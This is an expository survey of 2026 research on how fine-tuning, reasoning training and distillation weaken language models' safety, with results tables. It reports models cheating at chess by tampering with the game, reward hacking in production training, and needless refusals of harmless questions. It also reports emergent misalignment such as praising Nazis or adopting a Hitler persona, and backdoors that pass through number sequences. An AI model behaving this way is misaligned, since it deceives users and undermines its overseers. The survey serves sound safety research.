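Two larger comparisons from 2026 seem to disagree about reasoning models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models with manipulative prompts, including 56 jailbreak techniques. The three safest were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. The ranking used each model's worst result across several further attacks, averaged over five datasets. A reasoning model failed if either its reasoning or its final answer was unsafe, so the scoring didn't favour these models.

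*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the chat models they came from. On prompts written to draw out harmful answers, the average safety score fell from 80 percent for the chat models to 20 percent for versions distilled from stronger reasoning models.

Li, Zhen and colleagues ranked finished models from different developers, so their ranking can't show that reasoning made the best ones safe. They also compared the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with the models these were built from. The distilled versions were consistently less safe, which agrees with Kini and colleagues' findings.

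The most likely explanation for these conflicting results is that reasoning can help a model that has learned to use it for safety, while reasoning training without safety data tends to weaken refusals. Yong and Bach's fix supports this, since the same model trained on the same reasoning problems became much safer when they added 50 safety examples. They also cite Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models became substantially safer when forced to answer without thinking. Without suitable safety training, the reasoning itself seems to contribute to a model's unsafe answers.

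Reasoning training can make a model worse at refusing harmful requests and also make it refuse more harmless ones. Kini and colleagues gave models short descriptions of everyday actions and asked whether each was morally wrong. After supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, the average refusal rate on these harmless questions rose from 0.5 to 82.7 percent, and accuracy fell from 59.1 to 25.7 percent. The same group of models also wrote more toxic text, even when the instructions prohibited it.

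The type of reasoning training also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average toxicity score under neutral instructions from 17.7 to 41.9 percent, compared with a score of 31.4 percent for reinforcement learning. But the models trained with reinforcement learning showed the largest increase in stereotyping. These are averages over different sets of models, so they don't prove that one method is generally safer than another.

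### Defences and what they cost

The easiest precaution is to use LoRA instead of training all the weights. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA prevented nearly all the damage from 100 examples and preserved general knowledge better, but the protection weakened with more data, especially in Llama. They also tried ASAM, a training method designed to find weights at which small changes have less effect. With 100 examples, it lowered the rate only from 75.4 to 63.3 percent in Llama and from 63.6 to 32.7 percent in Qwen.

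A developer can also mix safety examples into the new data. Hsiung and colleagues tested this on their seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with the full set of original safety data. In one version, safety examples made up 3 percent of the fine-tuning data. In another, 1 percent of the data consisted of examples that linked a secret phrase to safe answers, and they included that phrase in the prompt when the model was used. The phrase triggers a backdoor that the developer plants to make the model safer.

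| Defence | Harmful answers after Alpaca | Answer quality after Alpaca (out of 10) | Harmful answers after SAMSum | Summary score after SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 5.96 | 29.7% | 51.0% |
| Safety examples | 21.7% | 5.66 | 2.7% | 51.2% |
| Secret phrase | 3.7% | 5.26 | 2.0% | 50.2% |

The secret phrase worked best but seems to have lowered the quality of ordinary answers after training on Alpaca. In the version built with 5,000 dissimilar safety examples, quality fell by only 0.1 points, so the effect is uncertain. The phrase also protects a model only while its developer controls the prompt, since anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out. Both defences did poorly against the 100 list-style examples. The model still gave harmful answers to 60.7 percent of requests with safety examples and 53.7 percent with the secret phrase, even though the safety examples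 made up 10 percent of the data.

Repairing a model after further training takes few examples, but can have side effects. Fifty safety examples removed the harmful answers from a Llama model trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples. In one version, this also cut its score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, by 10.6 points, though its other scores hardly changed. Safety data can also be added much earlier. Maini and colleagues found that refusal examples in pretraining made refusals more likely to survive mathematics training.

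Screening the new data avoids training on the most damaging examples. The method from Wang, Zhang and colleagues requires computing a gradient for every example, and it needs harmful data and extra training runs to find the two reference directions. A company might also have to discard examples it needs for its task. Roh and colleagues had good results with a simpler method for speech models, keeping only the recordings least similar to harmful ones. An instruction in the system prompt also reduced harmful answers to nearly zero without retraining.

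Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can apply such protections for their customers. When Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on Alpaca and Dolly, the model became less harmful. OpenAI seems to have added safeguards during training or in use, but it doesn't disclose the method. Other developers therefore can't copy it or tell whether the refusals come from the weights or from a filter around the model.

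## Stray bad examples that a matching prompt can reactivate

Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, but training on one narrow kind of harmful data can change its behaviour much more widely. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

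Developers can make the bad behaviour disappear from ordinary tests, for example by mixing good examples into the training data. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that it may return when a prompt resembles the bad training examples. This is much like a backdoor, except that nobody has to plant it. An attacker could exploit it by guessing the cue, or an ordinary user could trigger it by accident.

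Dubiński and colleagues mostly tested models with eight open-ended questions from the earlier research, such as how to make money quickly. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned. They excluded incoherent answers and, in most tests, answers that just repeated the task from training by giving a recipe or writing code.

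### Poisonous fish recipes

In the simplest experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. Twenty percent were for fish or seafood dishes, and each of these included a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe recipes without fish. The team then asked each test question in an ordinary version and a sea-related one. These are the three pairs that the paper highlights:

| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea-related version |
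|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% (on a fishing trip) |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% (at a seafood dinner) |

The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, so a developer who ran only ordinary tests would have seen nothing wrong.

GPT-4.1, however, gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10 percent of the recipes were poisonous. The cue can also be broader than the training data suggests. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It gave misaligned answers 5.4 percent of the time without a cue, 17.8 percent with a sea-related cue and 25.3 percent after a sentence about cooking. An unrelated everyday sentence raised the rate only to 7.5 percent.

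### Diluting insecure code with good data

The fish recipes closely resembled the safe ones. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with helpful answers to ordinary chat questions, which look very different from code. They tested the models with no system prompt and with one that told the model to write its answer inside a piece of Python code.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding-style prompt |
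|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even a small share of good data removed nearly all the misalignment that appeared without a cue, but adding more did little to reduce the misalignment that appeared with one. In GPT-4o, cutting insecure code from 90 to 20 percent of the training mixture lowered the rate of misalignment with a cue by less than three percentage points. Models trained on only 5 percent insecure code still showed some misalignment when given the coding prompt.

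GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, found that eight harmful answers shown as examples in a prompt can make some models broadly misaligned without any training, but this prompt contained nothing harmful to imitate.

Other coding cues worked too, including a note that the user was a Python programmer. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, both with insecure code and with bad security advice. But it doesn't appear in every model. When Mai and Kaczér trained Qwen2.5-7B on similar mixtures of code and chat, at most 2.4 percent of the answers it gave with the coding prompt were misaligned.

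### Why the cue survives dilution

Mai and Kaczér argue that the model learns to behave badly whenever code comes up because of a misleading correlation in the mixture, where every conversation about code has a bad answer and every other conversation has a good one. As with a planted backdoor, adding more ordinary conversations doesn't correct this, because they don't contain the cue.

To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice and added good examples equal to 20 percent of that data. In some versions, half of these examples began with a sentence describing the user's situation. For instance, a user might mention being overwhelmed by security alerts, then ask an unrelated question and get a normal answer. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions that followed a sentence about the trained subject:

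| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with an everyday situation | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with a situation from the bad data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating the good examples without a situation sentence worked no better than using ordinary examples, so the benefit came from the sentence. This supports the explanation. However, sentences about everyday situations also helped a great deal, so the models may have partly learned a more general lesson, that a description of the user's situation is no reason to answer badly.

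The method confines the bad behaviour but doesn't remove it. When users directly asked for advice on the trained subject, more than 90 percent of the answers were still misaligned. The method also covers only the cues that appear in the added examples.

A model may learn to associate a cue with bad behavior even when the dataset has no good examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained only on harmful examples containing a cue. They behaved far worse with the cue than without it, even when the cue was reworded. This may be because they had already learned in earlier training to behave well without the cue.

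### Training on good data afterwards

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment in a model might try to fix it with more training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful chat answers. After all 10,000, almost none of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 0.41 percent of its answers with the coding prompt.

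That was about ten times the rate without the prompt, but 0.41 percent is only about ten answers out of 2,400, since the team sampled eight questions 100 times in each of three runs. So in GPT-4o, training on good data afterwards removed far more of the cued misalignment than mixing did. Dubiński and colleagues describe the misalignment that remained in GPT-4.1 as substantial, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 some remained even after training on about 43,000 good examples.

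Quick repairs can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Labelling bad behaviour as requested

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data instead of the answers. Suppose some of the museum chatbot's training conversations contain rude replies. The museum could add an instruction such as "be rude" to the prompts in those conversations, then leave it out when real visitors use the chatbot. The chatbot can then learn to be rude on request without becoming rude in general. The risk is that the instruction becomes a cue, so a visitor who writes something similar could trigger the rude replies.

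The original research on emergent misalignment included a similar case, in which users asked for insecure code to use in teaching. Models trained on this data seemed safe. When Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 with questions framed as preparation for a class, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same framing.

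They also trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as evil. Inoculation prevented the misalignment when the models were tested without a system prompt, but the misalignment returned with harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to be honest and direct. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. However, the secure-code models were trained without the evil prompt, so this control can't separate the effect of the insecure code from the effect of training with that prompt.

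Another experiment builds on the December 2025 paper *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*. In that paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions also asked for an unusual answer format. The model behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format, in which case it often called itself Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

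The model apparently inferred whom the facts described and took on the rest of that person's character. A fact such as a favourite composer is harmless by itself, so a filter that checks examples one at a time could miss the danger.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated this training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then asked the models their names, always in the unusual format. When the prompt left out the instruction, seven of the ten inoculated models called themselves Hitler in at most 1 percent of answers, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. When the prompt included it, the inoculated models did so almost every time, while the uninoculated models never did. Inoculation had therefore made an otherwise harmless instruction a strong trigger for the behavior.

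Evidence about looser cues is harder to interpret. Asking the models to be funny in role-play brought the persona back in some inoculated models, but it also raised the persona's rate in uninoculated ones from 31 to 69 percent. With a different inoculation prompt, only the prompt itself and close paraphrases brought the persona back.

### Using the model's own answers

Most of these experiments trained a model on answers that another model had written, which researchers call off-policy data. With on-policy data, the model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues compared the two by having models write bad answers under an inoculation prompt and then training on those answers. The table shows how often the models were misaligned when the test included the inoculation prompt or a similar framing:

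| Model and training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false answers to trivia questions | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false answers to trivia questions | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false answers to trivia questions | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3% | 1.3% |

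On-policy data helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably, but made little difference to Qwen3-32B on trivia. The team also sorted false trivia answers from five models into five groups by how probable each answer was under the model being trained. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on the most probable group, its misalignment rate was 0.2 percent. The rate rose to 8.7 percent with the fourth group, then fell slightly with the fifth, the least probable. Qwen3-32B showed a similar trend. This fits the earlier finding that unfamiliar answers do more damage to refusals.

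Without inoculation, training a model on its own outputs does not prevent misalignment. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 76.8 percent of ordinary questions after training on its own bad security advice with no teaching context, compared with 56.3 percent after training on another model's advice.

Including the reasoning behind an answer in the training data may also help, such as an explanation that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 3.1 percent of the time after training on answers with reasoning, and 6.3 percent after training on the same answers without it. Dubiński and colleagues also compare these rates with the 18.4 percent in the table, but that experiment used answers of at most eight words, while these had at least 20, so some of the drop from 18.4 percent may come from the length. Reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B, which was misaligned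 17.0 percent of the time.

### Making the cue narrower

If inoculation leaves a cue behind, developers could try to make it harder to trigger. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, inoculated the bad examples but gave a small set of clean ones a variety of ordinary prompts. The clean examples made up 5 percent of the data, so the team repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. In all six set-ups, the resulting models misbehaved less under unrelated prompts than models given standard inoculation. Bad examples mistakenly labelled as clean substantially reduced the benefit, so developers should leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

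Another idea is to replace the inoculation prompt with an invented token that never occurs in ordinary text. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave when this token is present. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21 percent of the time. When the prompt mentioned a "quarantine" mode but did not include the token, the rate rose to 51 percent. Both rates were zero before the risky fine-tuning.

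*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports more success with a learned label that typed text rarely matches. But on one task the label turned out to be an instruction to be mean, and typing that instruction made most of the models harass people.

### Cues in ordinary training data

Researchers chose the bad examples in all these experiments. Real post-training data can also contain cues that nobody intended, because developers assemble it from many collections, each with its own wording and format. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public.

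One collection of training examples teaches the model to correct false assumptions. In about 250 of them, the user asks when someone invented something they didn't invent, and the correct reply says that they didn't invent it. When asked questions in this format, the trained model also denied true claims, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues then trained models with fewer of these examples, or with extra questions about real inventors. Both changes made the false denials less common, which is good evidence that the imbalance in the data caused them.

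Some cues had even less to do with the subject. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a question used formal words such as "elucidate". That word appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses were in one coding dataset.

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning strengthened some accidental cues and weakened others, but didn't generally remove them. The cues also appeared in the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3. In Claude models, adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced similar failures, so tests without a system prompt may overstate how often users see them.

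Murray and colleagues studied mistakes such as false denials and needless refusals, which are much less serious than broad misalignment. Their results make it plausible that stray harmful examples in a large dataset could leave a cue too, but don't show how often this happens.

### Production training

Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on small, artificial datasets, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now well behind the leading models. Production models also go through extensive reinforcement learning.

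The closest evidence comes from a study of Anthropic's production reinforcement learning by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues discuss. The models in the study learned to cheat on training tasks and became misaligned more generally. Safety training then removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents. Conditional misalignment can therefore arise in realistic training too.

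Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it worked better in those experiments partly because the training was on-policy and included reasoning. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the reduction doesn't show how the models would behave with it.

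Reinforcement learning can also create an accidental cue. O'Brien, Young and colleagues rewarded a 120-billion-parameter model for giving risky advice and for following detailed formatting instructions. Adding similar formatting instructions to the test questions made its answers more misaligned. The invented token didn't prevent this, but the formatting instructions made almost no difference with ordinary inoculation prompting.

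## What distillation passes from one model to another

Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one because this is cheaper than teaching it the same skills from scratch. But the small model can change in ways its developer didn't intend. It may refuse fewer harmful requests or inherit a backdoor, even if every training example looks harmless. What it inherits depends partly on whether it learns from the larger model's written answers or from the probabilities that model assigns to each possible next token.

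### Two ways to imitate a teacher

The simpler method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. At each position, the student is trained only on the one token the teacher produced.

The other method trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If a visitor asks the museum chatbot where the café is, the teacher might follow "The café is" with "upstairs" at 90 percent, "outside" at 9 percent and "secret" at 1 percent. Only about one in a hundred written answers would contain "secret", but a student that matches probabilities gets the 1 percent figure every time. A hidden behaviour may show up only in small differences in probability like this.

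Developers can combine the two. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained students to minimise

L = (1 − α) L_CE + α L_KD.

L is the total loss. L_CE, the cross-entropy, is −ln q(y | x), where x is the prompt, y is a reference answer and q(y | x) is the probability the student gives that answer. L_KD is the KL divergence described earlier, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between L_CE and L_KD.

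In the café example, suppose the student gives the three words probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the reference answer is "upstairs". Then L_CE is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and L_KD is 0.23. With α at 0.5, the value Budathoki and colleagues used, the total loss is 0.37. Training with α at 0 would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which counts as distillation only if the teacher wrote the reference answers. In their study, the reference answers came from Dolly, the public collection of everyday instructions.

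### Refusals lost during harmless distillation

Budathoki and colleagues started with students that already refused most harmful requests. Each learned from a larger model in the same family, using only Dolly's harmless examples. In some runs the examples had the model's usual chat format, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. In others they were plain text. The researchers then tested every student in the chat format on harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar collection, SORRY-Bench. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

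| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat format | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
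| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

Distillation in the chat format made every student less safe on both tests. But in three of the six rows, fine-tuning on the same examples without a teacher reduced safety at least as much, so the decline there looks like the effect of benign fine-tuning described earlier. In the other three, the decline was less than half as large without a teacher. Llama's HarmBench result, which was 17 points higher with a teacher than without one, is the clearest sign that the teacher made things worse.

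Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the format the student sees. To test this, they varied the student's and teacher's formats separately:

| Teacher's format | Student's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Chat | Plain | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Plain | Chat | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

These results don't support the paper's conclusion. When only the student used the chat format, both models stayed within about two points of their original rates. The large losses came when the teacher used it too. Llama also had a large loss when both used plain text, so its losses seem to depend on whether the formats match. A student may simply learn less when the teacher is given the examples in a different format. Checking this would require the mismatched students' scores on ordinary tasks.

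Distillation also changed the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity between a student's direction before and after distillation was 0.53 to 0.75 with the chat format and 0.97 to 0.99 with plain text. The larger change with the chat format fits the greater damage it caused. But plain-text distillation raised Llama's HarmBench rate by 17.6 points while leaving its direction almost unchanged, so the change in direction can't fully explain the damage.

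Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling with plain text and then using the student in the chat format, but this may hide some of the damage. Gemma distilled with plain text had a SORRY-Bench rate of 19.2 percent when tested in the chat format and 41.0 percent in plain text. The original model's rate in plain text was about 20 percent, so most of the increase came from distillation. A company that controls the format might still benefit, but anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the chat markers.

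### Learning from a safer teacher

Distilling refusals from a safer model may not avoid the problem. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three student models on answers from a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 different prompts, some in languages that weren't in the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1 percent of the test prompts.

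| Student | Before | All of the teacher's answers | Only simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became easier to jailbreak after training on all the answers, although Llama's increase was small enough to be due to chance. The increases for Gemma and Qwen held up across several random seeds. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar result, 19.8 percent.

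Zhang and colleagues suspected that the style of the teacher's answers was part of the problem. A judge model classed 57 percent of them as simple refusals and 33 percent as "boundary" answers, which discussed a sensitive subject without giving help the teacher treated as harmful. A museum guide, for example, might decline to reveal the answer to a treasure hunt but explain how such hunts usually work. A less capable chatbot trained to imitate the guide could learn to discuss the hunt without learning what to withhold.

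Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally and roughly halved Gemma's rate compared with training on all the answers. This supports the explanation, but the dataset of simple refusals was also smaller. A fairer comparison would use a random sample of the teacher's answers of the same size. The students' mathematics scores fell with either dataset, so removing the boundary answers didn't prevent all the side effects.

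### Backdoors that pass to the student

A teacher may also have a backdoor that its owner doesn't know about. If the student's developer never uses the trigger, the teacher's answers will look normal, so it seems unlikely that the student could learn the backdoor from them.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this with teachers that refused harmless requests when a trigger appeared. An attacker could use such a backdoor to disable an assistant by putting the trigger in a document it reads. The researchers used four triggers, each in separate teachers, and the teachers refused almost every time their trigger appeared.

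The students trained on either 3,000 answers to ordinary questions or 3,000 number sequences that the teacher had continued, and never on the backdoor examples. For each kind of data, some students trained on the text the teacher wrote and others learned to match its output probabilities.

Students learned essentially none of the triggered refusal behavior from written answers or written numbers. With the trigger, students trained on these refused an average of 1.7 percent of requests, slightly less than the 2.2 percent for the original models. Students trained to match probabilities refused 20.5 percent. The highest rate was 85.5 percent, in a four-billion-parameter Gemma model that learned from ordinary questions. That student refused only about 4 percent of requests without the trigger, so it had learned to refuse mainly when the trigger was present.

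Mansurov and colleagues explain that a backdoored teacher usually writes a normal answer when the trigger is absent, so its text contains little evidence of the backdoor. Its token probabilities can still contain traces of the backdoor, and the student receives those traces at every position, even when the teacher never writes the planted reply.

The choice of trigger also matters. The 85.5 percent result came from a trigger made of several common words. With this trigger, students that matched probabilities on ordinary questions refused 57.5 percent of requests on average, compared with about 22 percent for the other three triggers. Each of these words can appear by itself in the training questions and slightly raise the teacher's probability of refusing.

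This explanation comes from an earlier paper by De Muri, Vero and colleagues, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025). They planted backdoors that made teachers comply with harmful requests, then trained students to match the teachers' probabilities on clean data. When the triggers were rare, the students complied with less than 6 percent of harmful requests containing them. When the triggers combined common words, the rate reached about 60 percent. A rare trigger can therefore make a backdoor less likely to reach the student, even as it makes the backdoor harder to find in the teacher.

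The two studies don't fully agree about rare triggers, since Mansurov and colleagues found some transfer with them. Their teacher models had much stronger backdoors than most of the rare-trigger backdoors De Muri and colleagues tested, and refusing may be easier for a safety-tuned student to learn than complying. Mansurov and colleagues also ran most experiments with only one random seed, so the exact rates are uncertain.

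### A backdoor hidden in numbers

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that number sequences can carry a backdoor from one model to another surprisingly well. The researchers trained teacher models with nine billion parameters to answer in French when a prompt included a woman's name and in English otherwise. They then trained students from the same base model on the teachers' number sequences, which contained no names and no French.

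The students answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and 0.0 percent of prompts with men's names or no names. They also did so for 20.2 percent of prompts with women's names that the teacher hadn't seen in training. The rate varied from 15.0 to 38.8 percent across three runs, so the average is only a rough guide, but no run produced French answers without the trigger.

This seems to contradict the finding that written numbers passed on almost nothing. But the students in the main experiment were matching the teacher's probabilities, not just copying its numbers. The training set was also much larger:

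| Study | What the student learned from | Training examples | Planted behaviour with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansurov and colleagues | Written answers or numbers | 3,000 | 1.7% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Probabilities for numbers | 3,000 | 9.9% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Probabilities for ordinary answers | 3,000 | 31.0% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Probabilities for numbers | 90,000 | 23.5% |
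| Dubiński and colleagues | Written numbers | 4.5 million | 17.0% at its highest, 8.5% at the end |

The students in *Beyond Owls* made 16 passes through the 90,000 examples, compared with three passes through 3,000 examples in the other study, so they processed 160 times as many examples in total. Dubiński and colleagues also kept only the half of the number sequences most characteristic of the teacher, which probably strengthened the signal.

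A student trained on written numbers alone didn't start answering prompts with women's names in French until it had seen about 3.4 million examples. This result comes from a single student and a different teacher, so it doesn't measure exactly how much probabilities help. Training on written outputs makes a backdoor less likely to spread, but the result shows that it can still spread if there are enough of them.

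The studies also differ in their models, planted behaviours and training methods. An answer in French is easy to recognise and needs no new knowledge, because the student can already write French. A more complicated backdoor, such as one that makes an agent run an attacker's command, might be harder to pass on through numbers, but neither study tested that.

### Subliminal learning

*Beyond Owls* builds on an effect called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described the effect using a teacher that preferred owls. The teacher generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. Broad misalignment can spread in the same way. The version published in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in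 data* (2026), reports that filtering out references to the trait didn't prevent the transfer.

Distillation can also pass on more practical behaviour, such as cheating. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher cheat in a chess task that a model can win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students of teachers without this tendency did so in at most 7.3 percent, so training on numbers alone didn't cause the increase.

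Subliminal learning usually happens only when the teacher and student share a base model. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem from the original research that helps explain why. If the student starts with the weights the teacher had before acquiring the trait, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

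A simplified version of the argument shows where the shared weights matter. Let d be the change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that describes how the base model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

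d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, K. If it learns the same change in outputs, the overlap is (Kd) · (Jd), which can be positive, negative or zero.

The theorem covers one small training step and doesn't predict how strongly the trait will appear. Ordinary training takes many steps, and the student may move towards the teacher without a noticeable change in behaviour.

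### How much has to be shared

A shared base model helps a teacher pass a preference to a student, but it is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. They trained students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and control students on sequences from teachers without the preference. They then measured how much more probability the students gave to the animal's name than their matching controls did.

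| What the teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred even when the models shared neither, though it was usually tiny. The last column leaves out students that didn't beat every control, so the typical effect was smaller than that column shows. Sharing only the starting weights preserved much less transfer than sharing the whole pretraining run, which resembles what Chang and colleagues found with jailbreaks.

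The advantage of shared starting weights may not hold for all models. In one-billion-parameter OLMo models, the median rise was 9.6 points when the models had the same base model, 2.1 points when they shared starting weights but not a pretraining corpus, and 3.4 points when they shared a corpus but not starting weights.

Text that looks normal can also pass a trait between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring positive sentiment about subjects including New York City and Ronald Reagan this way. Word choice and tone may affect many models similarly, while a slight preference for certain numbers usually affects only a closely related model.

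Researchers still disagree about what the numbers contain. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network whose outputs only a very similar network could decode, and notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. But Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched how often the teacher had used each number. This kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. For some models, much of the signal is apparently just how often the teacher uses each number.

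### The steering-vector explanation

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a teacher's preference for owls could affect the numbers it writes. A steering vector is a fixed list of values added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Telling the teacher to love owls adds roughly such a vector to its activations. This shift makes the teacher talk about owls when the subject is animals, but it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student from the same base model can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which then affects what the student says about animals.

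Blank and colleagues computed the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with and without the instruction. They then measured how fine-tuning had shifted the student's activations. This shift pointed in a similar direction to the teacher's vector, while the shift in a student trained on ordinary numbers showed little similarity to it.

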